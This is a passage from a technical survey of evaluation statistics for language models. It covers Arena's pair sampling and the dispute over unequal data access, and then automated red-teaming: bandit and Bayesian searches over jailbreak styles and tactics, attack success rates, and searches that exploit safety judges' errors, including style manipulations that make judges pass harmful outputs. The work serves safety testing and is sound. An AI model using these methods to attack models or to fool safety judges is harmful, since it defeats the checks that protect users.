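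Under this rule every pair keeps some chance of selection, so Chiang and colleagues can weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's selection probability, as in the estimates of average failure rates. This weighting recovers the scores that an equal number of votes on every pair would give.

To test the rule, they fitted Bradley–Terry scores to 213,576 real votes and used the scores to simulate more. The number of votes the rule saved depended on what was being estimated. To estimate the win matrix, the table of every model's win rate against every other, to a precision of 0.2, the adaptive rule needed 4,400 votes and uniform sampling needed 6,800, or 54% more. To estimate the scores to a precision of 0.3, the adaptive rule needed 16,400 votes and uniform sampling needed 17,200, or 5% more.

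The likely reason is that the rule counts only direct votes. Each entry in the win matrix depends on the votes for that pair, so moving votes to neglected pairs greatly improves the estimate of the matrix. Bradley–Terry scores also use evidence from other pairs, so the difference between two models may be well estimated even when they have few direct votes. The simulated votes were made to fit the Bradley–Terry model, so the experiment could not show how well the rule works when real votes do not fit it.

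### The dispute over unequal exposure

Arena may no longer choose pairs by the 2024 formula. In December 2024 it published a policy that committed it to a consistent sampling rate across models, according to a critical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In the same passage, the critics report signs that disparities in sampling continued. The organisation, by then renamed LMArena, states in a later version of the policy that its ranking code is open and that a public changelog has recorded every change of method since September 2025 (LMArena, 2025).

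*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper critical of Arena, estimates that developers of proprietary models received 61.4% of all Arena data. The top two providers received 19.2% and 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The Decoder reports that the highest sampling rates for Google's and OpenAI's models exceeded 34%.

Extra votes make a score more precise without systematically raising it, as long as the Bradley–Terry model holds. But developers can train on the data they receive. In a controlled experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Any adaptive rule shows some models to voters more often than others, so this objection would apply even to a rule designed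 for purely statistical reasons.

Private testing can bias the scores directly. One provider tested 27 variants before publishing one. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Retiring models can also distort a ranking, especially when other models' scores depended on comparisons with them. The Decoder reports that Arena had deactivated 205 of 243 models without explanation. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of models, no number of votes within the groups can determine the gap between them.

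LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the paper's conclusions. It disputes a claim that open-source models make up 8.8% of the leaderboard and puts the share of open models at 40.9%. The two sides may disagree less than these figures suggest. The paper's shares of 61.4%, 29.7% and 8.8% add up to almost 100%, so the 8.8% probably covers only fully open-source models, not open-weight ones such as Llama. Together, the two kinds of open model make up 38.5%.

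Arena also argues that unequal data collection is not necessarily unfair and that the data help developers serve people's preferences. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) recounts this argument in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* and proposes that Arena release all its data. That would remove the advantage in training without requiring equal numbers of votes.

### Pairing models of similar strength

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025), another leaderboard, applies the formula p(1 − p) more directly. It collects votes inside two apps, and 98% of its 501,003 comparisons come from Joyland, an app for chatting with AI characters. A new model first plays placement matches. It meets the model in the middle of the ranking, then one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until it finds an even match or fewer than three candidates remain. After that, proximity sampling pairs it only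 with models within a set number of Elo points, favouring those it has met least often.

In a simulation with 100 models spread over 1,000 points, a well-chosen limit reduced the total variance of the scores, compared with random pairing, by 37% with 10,000 comparisons and by 32% with a million. Random pairing would have needed about 59% and 46% more comparisons for the same precision. These savings are much larger than the 5% for scores in Chiang and colleagues' simulation, probably in part because random pairing wastes many comparisons when the models' abilities differ so widely.

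The limit can also be too narrow. Suppose a tester wants to measure the gap between two models 1,000 points apart and can use evenly spaced models in between. With k steps and N comparisons divided equally among them, the variance of the estimated gap is k²/[Np(1 − p)], where p is the chance of a win in a single step. Ten steps of 100 points give a variance of 434/N, two steps of 500 points give 79/N, and comparing the two models directly gives 318/N. Because the errors in the steps add up, the ten-step chain needs more than five times as many comparisons as the two-step chain for the same precision, and more than direct comparison does. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, a limit of about 150 points gave the most accurate scores.

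The method was also tested by replaying 1,093,875 real votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 129 models. Proximity sampling did no better than Arena's historical sampling until the limit reached about 250 points, which allowed 56% of the comparisons. With a wider limit, it reduced the typical error in the scores to 3.07 points using 66% of the comparisons, while Arena's sampling needed more than 75% to reach 3.00. This saving of about an eighth is much smaller than the simulations suggested. Both errors are also understated, because the reference scores were calculated from all the votes, including the ones being tested.

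### When preferences form cycles

Proximity sampling never tests most distant pairs, so it relies on the Bradley–Terry model to predict their results. The model assumes a single score can describe each competitor. That assumption fails if preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the model gives all three equal scores. If the tester compares only A with B and B with C, the model ranks A first, B second and C last, and predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. More votes on the same two pairs would only make the tester more confident in the wrong ranking.

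In *UNICBE*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in 1.7 million Arena votes on 129 models. They excluded pairs with fewer than 50 comparisons and found 81 cycles of three models. Some of these are probably noise. A win rate based on 50 votes has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and three equally good models would appear to form a cycle by chance a quarter of the time.

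Wang and colleagues tried a model with two numbers per competitor, u and v, which can represent cycles. The probability that i beats j is the same S-shaped function as before, applied to uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ instead of θᵢ − θⱼ. If every v equals 1, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The values of v stayed close to 1 on Inclusion Arena's data and varied more on Chatbot Arena's, which suggests that a single score per model fits the app users' votes better. A tester can run the same check before restricting comparisons to close pairs, if the data include enough comparisons between distant ones.

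### Covering models and prompts evenly

Yuan and colleagues worry mainly that a model's score depends on which prompts and opponents it happens to be tested on. They had GPT-4o judge every pair of 20 models on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests. After they scaled the scores to an average of 1, a model's score on a single prompt differed from its overall score by more than 0.25 on average, and its score against a single opponent differed by about 0.05. Part of this gap is due to sample size, because a score on one prompt is based on 19 comparisons and a score against one opponent on 805.

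From this they argue that a tester should cover the combinations of models and prompts as evenly as possible. (Uniform sampling can cover them unevenly by chance.) Their method, UniCBE, scores each possible test of two models on one prompt. The score is proportional to the current uncertainty about the pair's win rate, and it halves for every earlier comparison of the same pair, every earlier use of the prompt with either model, and every earlier test of either model. The tester runs the test with the highest score. Most of the score comes from counts instead of results, so UniCBE is more like a balanced test plan than a search for surprising outcomes.

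In runs with 15 models and GPT-4o as the judge, UniCBE needed over 17% fewer comparisons than uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. The Arena rule did only slightly better than uniform sampling, and no better when the judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose verdicts were noisier. UniCBE lost the most accuracy when Yuan and colleagues removed the part of the score that balances pairs and prompts. UniCBE also did better than the other methods on human votes from MT-Bench, a set of conversations, although the small dataset made those results erratic.

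AlpacaEval's usual design, which compares every model with one fixed reference, did much worse than uniform sampling. The Bradley–Terry model explains part of the gap. Under that model, if all the models are equally good, the fixed-reference design needs twice as many votes as an even round-robin to estimate the difference between two non-reference models with the same precision.

UniCBE reduced the number of comparisons most in a test that started with 11 models and added another after every 2,000 comparisons. It gave most of the new comparisons to the new model and needed less than half as many as uniform sampling, which kept testing models that had already been measured well. A developer that regularly adds new versions to a ranking would face a similar situation.

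### Choosing pairs for their effect on the ranking

A tester who cares only about how the models rank could choose each comparison by its expected effect on the ranking. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, October 2026) tests several such rules on simulated judgements of 5 to 25 items. The rules are intended for marking school essays, where teachers pick the better of two pieces of work.

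The rank-change rule considers both possible results of each comparison and calculates how many pairs of items would swap places in the ranking. It selects the comparison with the highest expected number of swaps. A second rule aims to reduce the overlap between the items' posteriors. It maximises the expected value of

1 − (average posterior variance)/(variance of the posterior means)

which approaches 1 as the scores become well separated compared with their uncertainty. Jayasinghe and colleagues compared these rules with random selection and with plain entropy, which chooses the pair whose winner is most uncertain.

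The rules differ on the earlier example with models A, B and C. Plain entropy selects A and B, the closest pair. The overlap rule selects a comparison with C, where nearly all the uncertainty lies. The rank-change rule rates every pair equally, because no single result can change the order. Even if A lost the next comparison with B, its lead would shrink only from 10 points to 9. A natural remedy would be to consider batches of comparisons, as it is for the value of information.

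Plain entropy gave the most accurate rankings at low and moderate levels of noise. The overlap rule was most accurate only at the highest level, where plain entropy may have used too many comparisons on pairs with unreliable results. The difference there was small. With 10 items and 100 comparisons, the median ranking had 7% of pairs in the wrong order under the overlap rule and 9% under plain entropy. At the next level down, both rules put 4% of pairs in the wrong order.

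These results are compatible with the earlier warning about outcome entropy because they concern a different target, the ranking. Mistakes in a ranking mostly involve items with similar scores, and entropy selects those pairs. The rule could still waste a large budget on two items that really are equal. In a simulation with 15 items, it compared only 49% of the pairs. Choosing a random pair 20% of the time raised this to 72% without noticeably reducing accuracy. The paper's proof that the ranking eventually becomes correct also requires the tester to keep returning to every pair, which random choices ensure.

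### Choosing prompts to find the best model

A company choosing only one model does not need a full ranking. *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic et al., 2025) describes LLM Selector, a method that compares every candidate with the same baseline model and chooses which prompts to send to the judge.

The method starts by giving each candidate an equal probability of being the best. It assumes that the best model beats the baseline on a fixed share of prompts, draws on another share and loses on the rest. Suppose these shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, and candidates X and Y are equally likely to be the best. If X beats the baseline on a prompt and Y loses, the update multiplies X's probability by 0.6 and Y's by 0.2, so X becomes three times as likely as Y to be the best. If both win, their relative chances don't change. The most informative prompts are therefore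 those on which the leading candidates will probably get different verdicts.

Durmazkeser and colleagues predict the verdicts with ten crude judges that score answers higher when their wording resembles the other candidates' answers. The acquisition rule picks the prompt that is expected to leave the least entropy about which model is best. Every candidate must answer all the prompts in the pool in advance, so the method reduces judging but not model runs. Each selected prompt also requires a verdict on every candidate, which means 67 comparisons with the baseline for 68 models.

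The experiments covered 151 models and six benchmarks, and used an AI judge. The table compares how many prompts LLM Selector and the strongest of five other methods on each benchmark needed to find a model whose win rate was within a given distance of the best model's.

| Benchmark | Within 1 point | Within 2.5 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 59.6% fewer | 59.6% fewer | 58.4% fewer |
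| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 7.1% more | 31.0% fewer | 35.9% fewer |
| MT-Bench (conversations) | 40.0% fewer | 40.0% fewer | 42.7% fewer |
| Flickr30k (images) | 3.4% fewer | 6.3% fewer | 36.5% fewer |
| Bingo (images) | 7.7% fewer | 10.1% fewer | 6.0% more |
| MediQA (medical questions) | 13.7% fewer | 6.0% fewer | No difference |

This is a demanding comparison, because a tester would not know in advance which of the other methods would do best. But the savings varied widely, and the 40% saving on MT-Bench comes from only 80 conversations and six models. A method based on the Bradley–Terry model did well on AlpacaEval but was not competitive on the other benchmarks.

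### Rankings and absolute safety

Bradley–Terry scores can show that one model is safer than another but not that either is safe. The scores have no natural zero, because adding the same number to every score leaves all the predicted results unchanged.

Suppose a judge compares two models, A and B, on harmful requests. A model wins if it refuses when the other complies, and the tester discards the ties. If A fails on 0.1% of requests, B fails on 0.2% and their failures are independent, A wins two-thirds of the comparisons that remain. If A fails on 40% and B on 57%, A again wins two-thirds. Both cases give A a lead of 120 Elo points. To tell them apart, the tester has to count the ties where both models refuse separately from those where both comply, or measure at least one model's failure rate directly.

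None of the five studies of pairing and selection tested its method on comparisons of harmful behaviour. Chiang and colleagues state that their work measures helpfulness and overlooks safety, and suggest a parallel system for safety. Inclusion Arena removes refusals from its data before ranking the models, so a model gets no credit for correctly refusing a dangerous request. UniCBE's benchmarks contain general requests and conversations, and LLM Selector's medical questions test the quality of the answers. Jayasinghe and colleagues' simulations involved no AI models.

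The savings may not carry over to safety testing, because ties would be much more common. In the example with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, only 0.3% of comparisons would produce a winner. The tester would need about 37,500 comparisons to learn as much about the difference between the models as from 100 even matches without ties.

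## Searching for failures instead of measuring their rate

A red team looking for problems to repair needs many prompts, preferably of different kinds, that make the target model fail. It therefore chooses prompts that will probably cause failures, so its results are a poor guide to how often the model fails in general.

### What a search's success rate means

Suppose a target model always fails on 200 of the 10,000 prompts in a pool and never on the others, so its failure rate is 2%. A search with a good surrogate runs 300 prompts and finds 180 of the failures, a success rate of 60%. A search with a worse surrogate would have found fewer failures in the same model. The success rate would also eventually fall if the search continued, because only 20 failures remain.

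Reweighting cannot turn the 60% into a failure rate for the pool if the search always takes the highest-scoring prompt. But if the judge was right about all 180 failures, the pool's failure rate is at least 1.8%.

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports both a failure rate and a search success rate for BlenderBot-3B, an early open chatbot. In a random sample from a pool of a million machine-written messages, 0.8% led to an offensive reply. When a search chose messages from the same pool, 10.3% did, according to the same judge. At the random sample's rate, the pool would contain about 8,000 messages that lead to offensive replies, so the search found roughly a quarter of them by testing 2% of the pool.

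The tests most likely to find failures often do little to improve an estimate of the average failure rate. Neyman allocation, which is designed for estimating the average, gives few tests to a group of prompts that fails 98% of the time, but a search for failures should give that group many. A group that makes up most of the pool and fails 5% of the time has a large effect on the average, but testing it finds only about one failure in every 20 tests.

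### Exploration and exploitation

A red team that does not know where the failures are has to learn this as it searches. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Each option is an arm with an unknown chance of a reward, and the player wants as many rewards as possible from a limited number of pulls. For a red team, an arm can be a risk category, a topic or a style of prompt, and the reward is finding a failure. The team can exploit, by testing the arm with the highest failure rate so far, or explore, by testing an arm that has too few results to judge.

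The simplest compromise is the ε-greedy rule, which picks a random arm in a small share ε of the tests and the arm with the best record in the rest. Thompson sampling, described earlier, explores through random draws. The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, instead adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's observed failure rate:

score = f/n + c√(ln t/n)

Here f is the number of failures in n tests of the arm, t is the total number of tests across all arms, and c controls how much the rule explores. The best-known version, UCB1, sets c to √2. An arm's bonus shrinks as the arm gets more tests and grows slowly while other arms are tested, so the rule never stops testing an arm permanently.

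In an invented example, a red team has run 60 tests across three risk categories.

| Risk category | Tests | Failures | Observed failure rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Fraud | 15 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Weapons | 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

A greedy rule would test privacy again, but UCB1 chooses weapons because five passes are weak evidence of a low failure rate. (A failure rate can't exceed 1, but the rule uses the scores only to rank the arms.) If the next weapons test passes, the score for weapons falls to 1.17, which is still the highest. After four more passes in a row, it falls to 0.91, and the rule moves to fraud.

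Over a longer search, UCB1 mostly exploits the category with the highest observed failure rate. If the true failure rates are 30% for privacy, 20% for fraud and almost zero for weapons, it will run roughly 9,000 of 10,000 tests on privacy, 870 on fraud and 155 on weapons. About 29% of the tests will find a failure, compared with 17% if the tests were divided equally. The red team would have many examples of privacy failures but still know little about weapons, where a failure might do far more harm. A tester can counter this by giving failures in the more dangerous category a larger reward, or by setting a minimum number of tests for each category.

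### Bayesian red teaming and its baselines

Bayesian red teaming, the method Lee and colleagues tested on BlenderBot, treats each prompt as a separate option. A Gaussian process surrogate predicts the judge's score for each untested prompt from its similarity to the tested ones. The acquisition rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a prompt's score would exceed a reference value, counting any shortfall as zero. In ordinary optimisation the reference is the best score so far, which would lead the search towards ever more extreme outputs. Lee and colleagues cap the judge's score in the reference at the failure threshold, so a new prompt does not have to be worse than the worst one already found.

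With 20,000 tests on each of five pools, the search found between 2 and 13 times as many failures as random sampling. The gain was smallest on a pool of deliberately hostile messages, where a quarter of the random tests and half of the search's tests found failures.

Random sampling is an easy baseline to beat. A tester could instead score every message for offensiveness with a classifier that needs little compute, then run the highest-scoring messages without adapting to the results. When the search could use the same scores, its advantage over this fixed list varied widely. On the pool of a million messages, the search succeeded 12.4% of the time, compared with 7.8% for the list. On another machine-written pool, the rates were 52.5% and 41.5%. On the hostile messages they were 57.5% and 57.2%, and on a fourth pool both methods succeeded 4.8% of the time. Adaptive choice therefore added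 almost nothing where a message's offensiveness already predicted which replies would be offensive.

### Bandits over styles and instructions

Later systems use a language model, the attacker, to write new prompts, and a bandit to decide what kind of prompt it should write. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate attacker for each of ten prompt styles. These styles are the bandit's arms, and it chooses between them according to whether a safety classifier flags the target model's replies.

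The bandit helped less than training the attackers did. With untrained attackers and one attempt per request, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 38.5% of requests when the style was chosen at random and 50.9% when the bandit chose it. With trained attackers, the rates were 55.8% and 58.7%. The benchmark's test set has 104 requests, so the last difference is about three requests and could easily be noise. The judge was also crude, since it counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack.

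Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the bandit's choices can also show which styles each model is most vulnerable to, but those choices partly reflect the selection rule and its early luck. Against the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ε-greedy rule gave 71% of its tests to one style, while UCB gave that style 10%. The style UCB tested most received 35% of its tests, but only 6% under the ε-greedy rule. A table of failures and tests for each style, with intervals, would be a safer diagnosis.

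Having more arms makes the balance between exploration and exploitation more important. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) combine 50,500 harmful requests with 13,311 tactics collected from the internet. This gives hundreds of millions of possible instructions for the attacker, even when each uses only one tactic. That is too many for a bandit to try each one, so their bandit uses a small neural network to predict whether a combination will succeed from the meaning of its parts. Each result then changes the predictions for many similar combinations. In each round, the bandit scores 500 random candidates by a form of Thompson sampling and runs the best. After a combination succeeds, the bandit cannot choose it again.

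They ran 10,000 trials against each of three open-weight models. Random combinations succeeded 9–25% of the time, a bandit algorithm that explored widely 16–36%, and a greedier one 45–57%. The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B, the hardest of the three.

| Choice of instructions | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Average similarity of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
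| Cautious bandit | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Greedy bandit | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

The greedy bandit had five times as many successes as random choice but covered only 22% more requests. The cautious bandit had about a third as many successes as the greedy one but covered the most requests. The cautious version is therefore the better choice for a team that wants to know which requests the model will answer, despite its much lower success rate.

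A bandit's training on one model partly transferred to another. After training on the much smaller Mistral 7B, the greedy bandit succeeded on 25% of its attempts against Llama 3 70B without any further learning, compared with 9% for random choice. A tester could do much of the exploration on a cheap model before testing an expensive one.

Zymet and colleagues also report success against Mistral 7B on 100% of the requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and against Llama 3 70B on 93%. A request counts as a success if any of up to 150 attempts works, so these figures are not comparable with the success rates per attempt. The 150 attempts also don't include the bandit's 10,000 earlier training trials.

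A fair baseline for such a score is to repeat the plain request the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B Chat, with the randomness of its outputs set high. Within 50 attempts, 83% of the requests produced at least one output that the judge flagged. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same requests, also with about 50 attempts but with a different judge. Much of a search method's apparent success may therefore come from the number of attempts.

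### How ProEval looks for failures

ProEval, the Google DeepMind system described earlier, has a separate acquisition rule for finding failures. For each prompt the surrogate gives a predicted failure score μ and a standard deviation σ. The search rule is

score = σ² if μ + βσ ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise

The condition defines a set of likely failures, where λ is the score that counts as a failure and β controls how much a prompt's uncertainty counts toward including it. Within the set, the search chooses the prompts whose scores are most uncertain, as measured by the variance σ².

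Suppose λ is 0.5 and three prompts remain. Prompt 1 has a predicted score of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, prompt 2 has 0.6 with 0.3, and prompt 3 has 0.3 with 0.4. If β is 0, prompts 1 and 2 qualify, and the rule picks prompt 2, which is less likely to fail but would give more information. If β is 1, prompt 3 also qualifies, because 0.3 + 0.4 is above 0.5, and the rule picks it for its larger variance. ProEval's rule for averages has no threshold, so it might choose a prompt that will almost certainly pass if the result would give a lot of information about the rest of the pool.

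A pool may not contain the most important failures, so ProEval can also give the likely failures to a language model as examples and ask it for a new, harder question with the same features. In another version, a UCB bandit picks the topic of the new question. The examples can come from any topic, so the language model has to apply a pattern of failure from one topic to another.

Huang and colleagues tested failure discovery only on two reasoning tasks, school mathematics problems and yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps. Neither task included harmful requests. The target model was Gemini 2.5 Flash and the generator was Gemini 3 Pro. The results are averages over ten runs, each with a budget of 100 tests. The diversity score combines how evenly the questions cover the topics with how different they are in meaning, and its formula keeps it from exceeding 0.75. The table covers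 the version of the surrogate that uses ready-made measures of prompt similarity.

| Method | Failures, yes-or-no questions | Diversity | Failures, mathematics | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Likely-failure rule on the pool | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| New questions from random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
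| New questions from likely failures | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
| New questions from likely failures, with topic bandit | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

The two rows that differ only in how the examples were selected show the effect of choosing good examples most clearly. Using likely failures as examples produced nearly twice as many new failures as using random ones on the yes-or-no questions, and more than four times as many in mathematics.

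The topic bandit is harder to justify. On the yes-or-no questions, it found fewer failures than an unguided generator, though diversity increased modestly. In mathematics, it found slightly more failures than the version without topics, but it found fewer on the study's four other target models.

### When a search keeps finding the same failure

A search rewarded for every failure can keep repeating an easy one, submitting hundreds of rewordings of the same request and reporting hundreds of successes. Feffer and colleagues found that human red-teamers do something similar when time is short. The hundredth variant is much less useful for repairing a model than the first example of a new problem.

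One remedy is to include diversity in the acquisition rule. Lee and colleagues penalize prompts for sharing words and phrases with the failures already found, and increase the penalty when the collection becomes too repetitive. In all five pools, the failures from their search overlapped slightly less in wording than those from random sampling. But two prompts can have few words in common and still be requests for the same thing.

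A tester needs to check both how prompts spread over categories and how much they vary in meaning within each one, because a set of prompts can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier method designed for diversity scored well on a standard measure of distance in meaning, even though its prompts kept returning to a few types of harm. Several of the examples in the paper were requests for a person's home address. They therefore also measure how often two prompts fall into different harm categories. In the ProEval experiment, by contrast, the unguided yes-or-no questions covered the topics almost perfectly evenly but were more alike in meaning than those of any other method.

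Quotas give more direct control. Suppose the red team in the example with three risk categories guarantees each category at least 1,000 of the 10,000 tests. It would find about 2,600 failures instead of 2,870, but weapons would get 1,000 tests instead of 155. If the weapons prompts are a random sample of that category and the model passes all of them, the upper bound on the category's failure rate falls from about 2% to 0.3%. Quotas work only for categories the red team has thought of, so they cannot guarantee the discovery of a new type of harm.

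Yun and colleagues' Active Attacks method removes the reward for old failures by changing the target model. An attacker model learns by trial and error to write prompts that produce harmful replies. At intervals, the testers save the successful prompts, train a copy of the target model to refuse them, and reset the attacker. Prompts that exploit easy failures no longer work on the retrained copy, so the attacker has to find others. Diversity, measured by category, rose for about five rounds and then levelled off. Retraining added 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours.

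To compare Active Attacks with the earlier method, Yun and colleagues trained one copy of a target model on each method's prompts, then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31% of the time against the copy trained on the earlier method's prompts, while the earlier method's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the other copy. The gain of more than 400 times that the paper reports is the ratio of these two rates, not an increase in the number of failures found. The rates do show that Active Attacks covered nearly everything the earlier method found, and much that it missed.

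The collected prompts also helped protect other models. Llama 3.2 3B resisted 99% of the test attacks after training on prompts that Active Attacks found with a smaller model, compared with 56% after training on the earlier method's prompts.

The approach requires retraining the target model, which an outside tester usually doesn't have permission to do. The later prompts also cause failures in a retrained copy, not necessarily in the original model. Retraining can introduce new weaknesses as well as remove old ones, so a tester should run those prompts on the original before reporting them.

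### Searches that exploit the judge's mistakes

A search learns from the judge's verdicts, so it treats false alarms the same as real failures. Suppose a target model fails on 1% of outputs, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 2% of harmless outputs. In 10,000 outputs, the judge flags 100 failures and 198 harmless outputs, so only about a third of the flagged outputs are failures.

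A search can raise or lower the share of flagged outputs that are real failures. If it finds prompts on which the model fails half the time, the share will be 98%. But suppose it has two arms. On the first, the model fails 20% of the time and the judge flags 2% of the harmless outputs. On the second, the model never fails, but something about its replies leads the judge to flag 30% of them. The judge flags only about 22% of all outputs from the first arm, so a bandit algorithm will come to test the second more often. With equal numbers of tests on each arm, 39% of the flagged outputs would be real failures. Once the second arm has received nine-tenths of the tests, the share falls to 7%.

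Repeated attempts cause the same problem even without learning. If each harmless output has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 150 attempts per request will produce at least one flagged output for 95% of requests, even if the model never fails.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how often this happens in practice. People labelled 6,642 outputs that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, taken from four open-weight models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance. These judges are probably much more accurate over all outputs, because the selection left out the many obvious refusals. But a search returns only flagged outputs, so the lower accuracy is the relevant figure for a tester who wants to confirm them with a second judge.

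Using several judges did not solve the problem. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, which suggests that they share weaknesses.

Correcting for false alarms changed the ranking of the attacks. In one comparison, an attack that samples up to 10,000 outputs per request fell from the highest success rate to the lowest. But the correction multiplied the share of requests with a flagged output by the share of flagged outputs that were real failures, which treats each request as having only one flagged output. A request with several is more likely to include a real failure, so the corrected rate may be too low.

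The evidence that optimisation itself exploits the judge is weaker. One of the five attacks uses a judge's score to improve its prompts. On the outputs this attack produced from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge scored a harmful output above a harmless one only 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing and the lowest figure for any attack. But neither the judges' scores nor the harm that people saw in the outputs rose consistently as the attacks progressed. If the search had been exploiting its judge, the scores should have risen.

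*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If a third of flagged outputs are real failures and false flags are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one of eight flagged outputs is a real failure. False flags on the same request are probably not independent, so a person should check at least some of the flagged outputs.

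A search can also miss failures because the judge passes harmful outputs. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of an output could raise the share of harmful outputs a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Some deliberate manipulations made certain judges pass every harmful output. A bandit would treat an arm with many of these missed outputs as safe and rarely return to it, and checking only the flagged outputs would never reveal the mistake. A tester therefore also needs people to read a random sample of the passed outputs from each arm.

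In the ProEval experiment, most judging errors hid failures. The question generator's answers served as the answer key. When Huang and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand, eight of the answers in the key were wrong. On five of the eight, the target model had made the same mistake and so passed. They conclude that the reported failure rates are underestimates, although eight questions are little evidence for this.

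### Allocation in real red-team exercises

These results come from research experiments and do not show how organisations divide their effort when testing a model before release. ProEval comes from a leading laboratory and the instruction bandit from the bank Capital One, but Huang and colleagues used benchmark questions, and Zymet and colleagues attacked open-weight models in an isolated research environment.

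An organisation can let readers scrutinise how it allocated its tests even if it did not use a bandit algorithm. For each risk category, it could publish the number of tests, how testers chose them, how many outputs the judge flagged and how many of those a person confirmed. Readers could then tell a category with few failures from one that received few tests.

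## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

If a model fails on one in a million requests, a service that answers a billion requests a day would produce about 1,000 failures every day. But a tester who runs a million tests has a 37% chance of seeing none. Measuring the failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100 million tests. By the rule of three, even showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

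A search may find a rare failure sooner, but it cannot measure how often the failure occurs. Several methods estimate that probability with far fewer tests than direct sampling would need, but each relies on an assumption to make up for the failures the tester did not observe.

### Rare outputs and rare prompts

If Q(x) is the probability that the model fails on prompt x, the failure rate is the average of Q(x) over all prompts. This average could be one in a million because the model fails once in a million outputs on every prompt, or because it always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. A tester can study the first kind of failure by repeating any prompt, but repeating an ordinary prompt reveals nothing about the second kind.

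Models that seem safe when tested once per request can give harmful answers to many more requests when sampled repeatedly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. With randomness switched off, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random outputs per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of this increase may come from safe answers misjudged as harmful, since more outputs create more chances for such errors.

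### Importance sampling of outputs

Importance sampling estimates a rare probability by drawing outputs from a different model, called the proposal, that fails more often. Each output then gets a weight to correct for the change of model. If p(x) is the probability that the target model produces output x, q(x) is the probability that the proposal does, and h(x) is 1 if the judge counts x as a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k outputs is

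(1/k) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] h(x)

This is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the target model can.

Suppose a target model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 outputs. A tenth of these answers are plain instructions, and the rest hide the instructions in a story. Two proposals each give a harmful answer half the time.

| Harmful answer | Target model | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
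|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.001% | 5% | 0.0002 | 49.9% | 0.00002 |
| Instructions in a story | 0.009% | 45% | 0.0002 | 0.1% | 0.09 |

About 50 of 100 outputs from the good proposal will be harmful, so the estimate will be close to 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, the correct value. Its standard error is a tenth of that. Direct sampling would need about a million outputs for the same precision.

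The poor proposal rarely produces stories. In 90% of runs, its 100 outputs include no harmful story, and the estimate is about 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. In another 9% of runs, they include exactly one harmful story, which has about 4,500 times the weight of a plain answer and raises the estimate to about 0.0009. Runs without a harmful story also look precise, because their calculated standard error is only about a tenth of the estimate.

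The ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target model. Every weight would then equal the true probability of a harmful answer, so a single output would be enough to estimate it. Building that proposal would require already knowing this probability, so testers have to use an approximation.

A good approximation is harder to find for long outputs, because the weight of a text is the product of one ratio per token. If the proposal makes every token of a 500-token answer 1% more likely than the target model does, the weight of the whole answer is about 1/145.

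### Making a proposal from the target model

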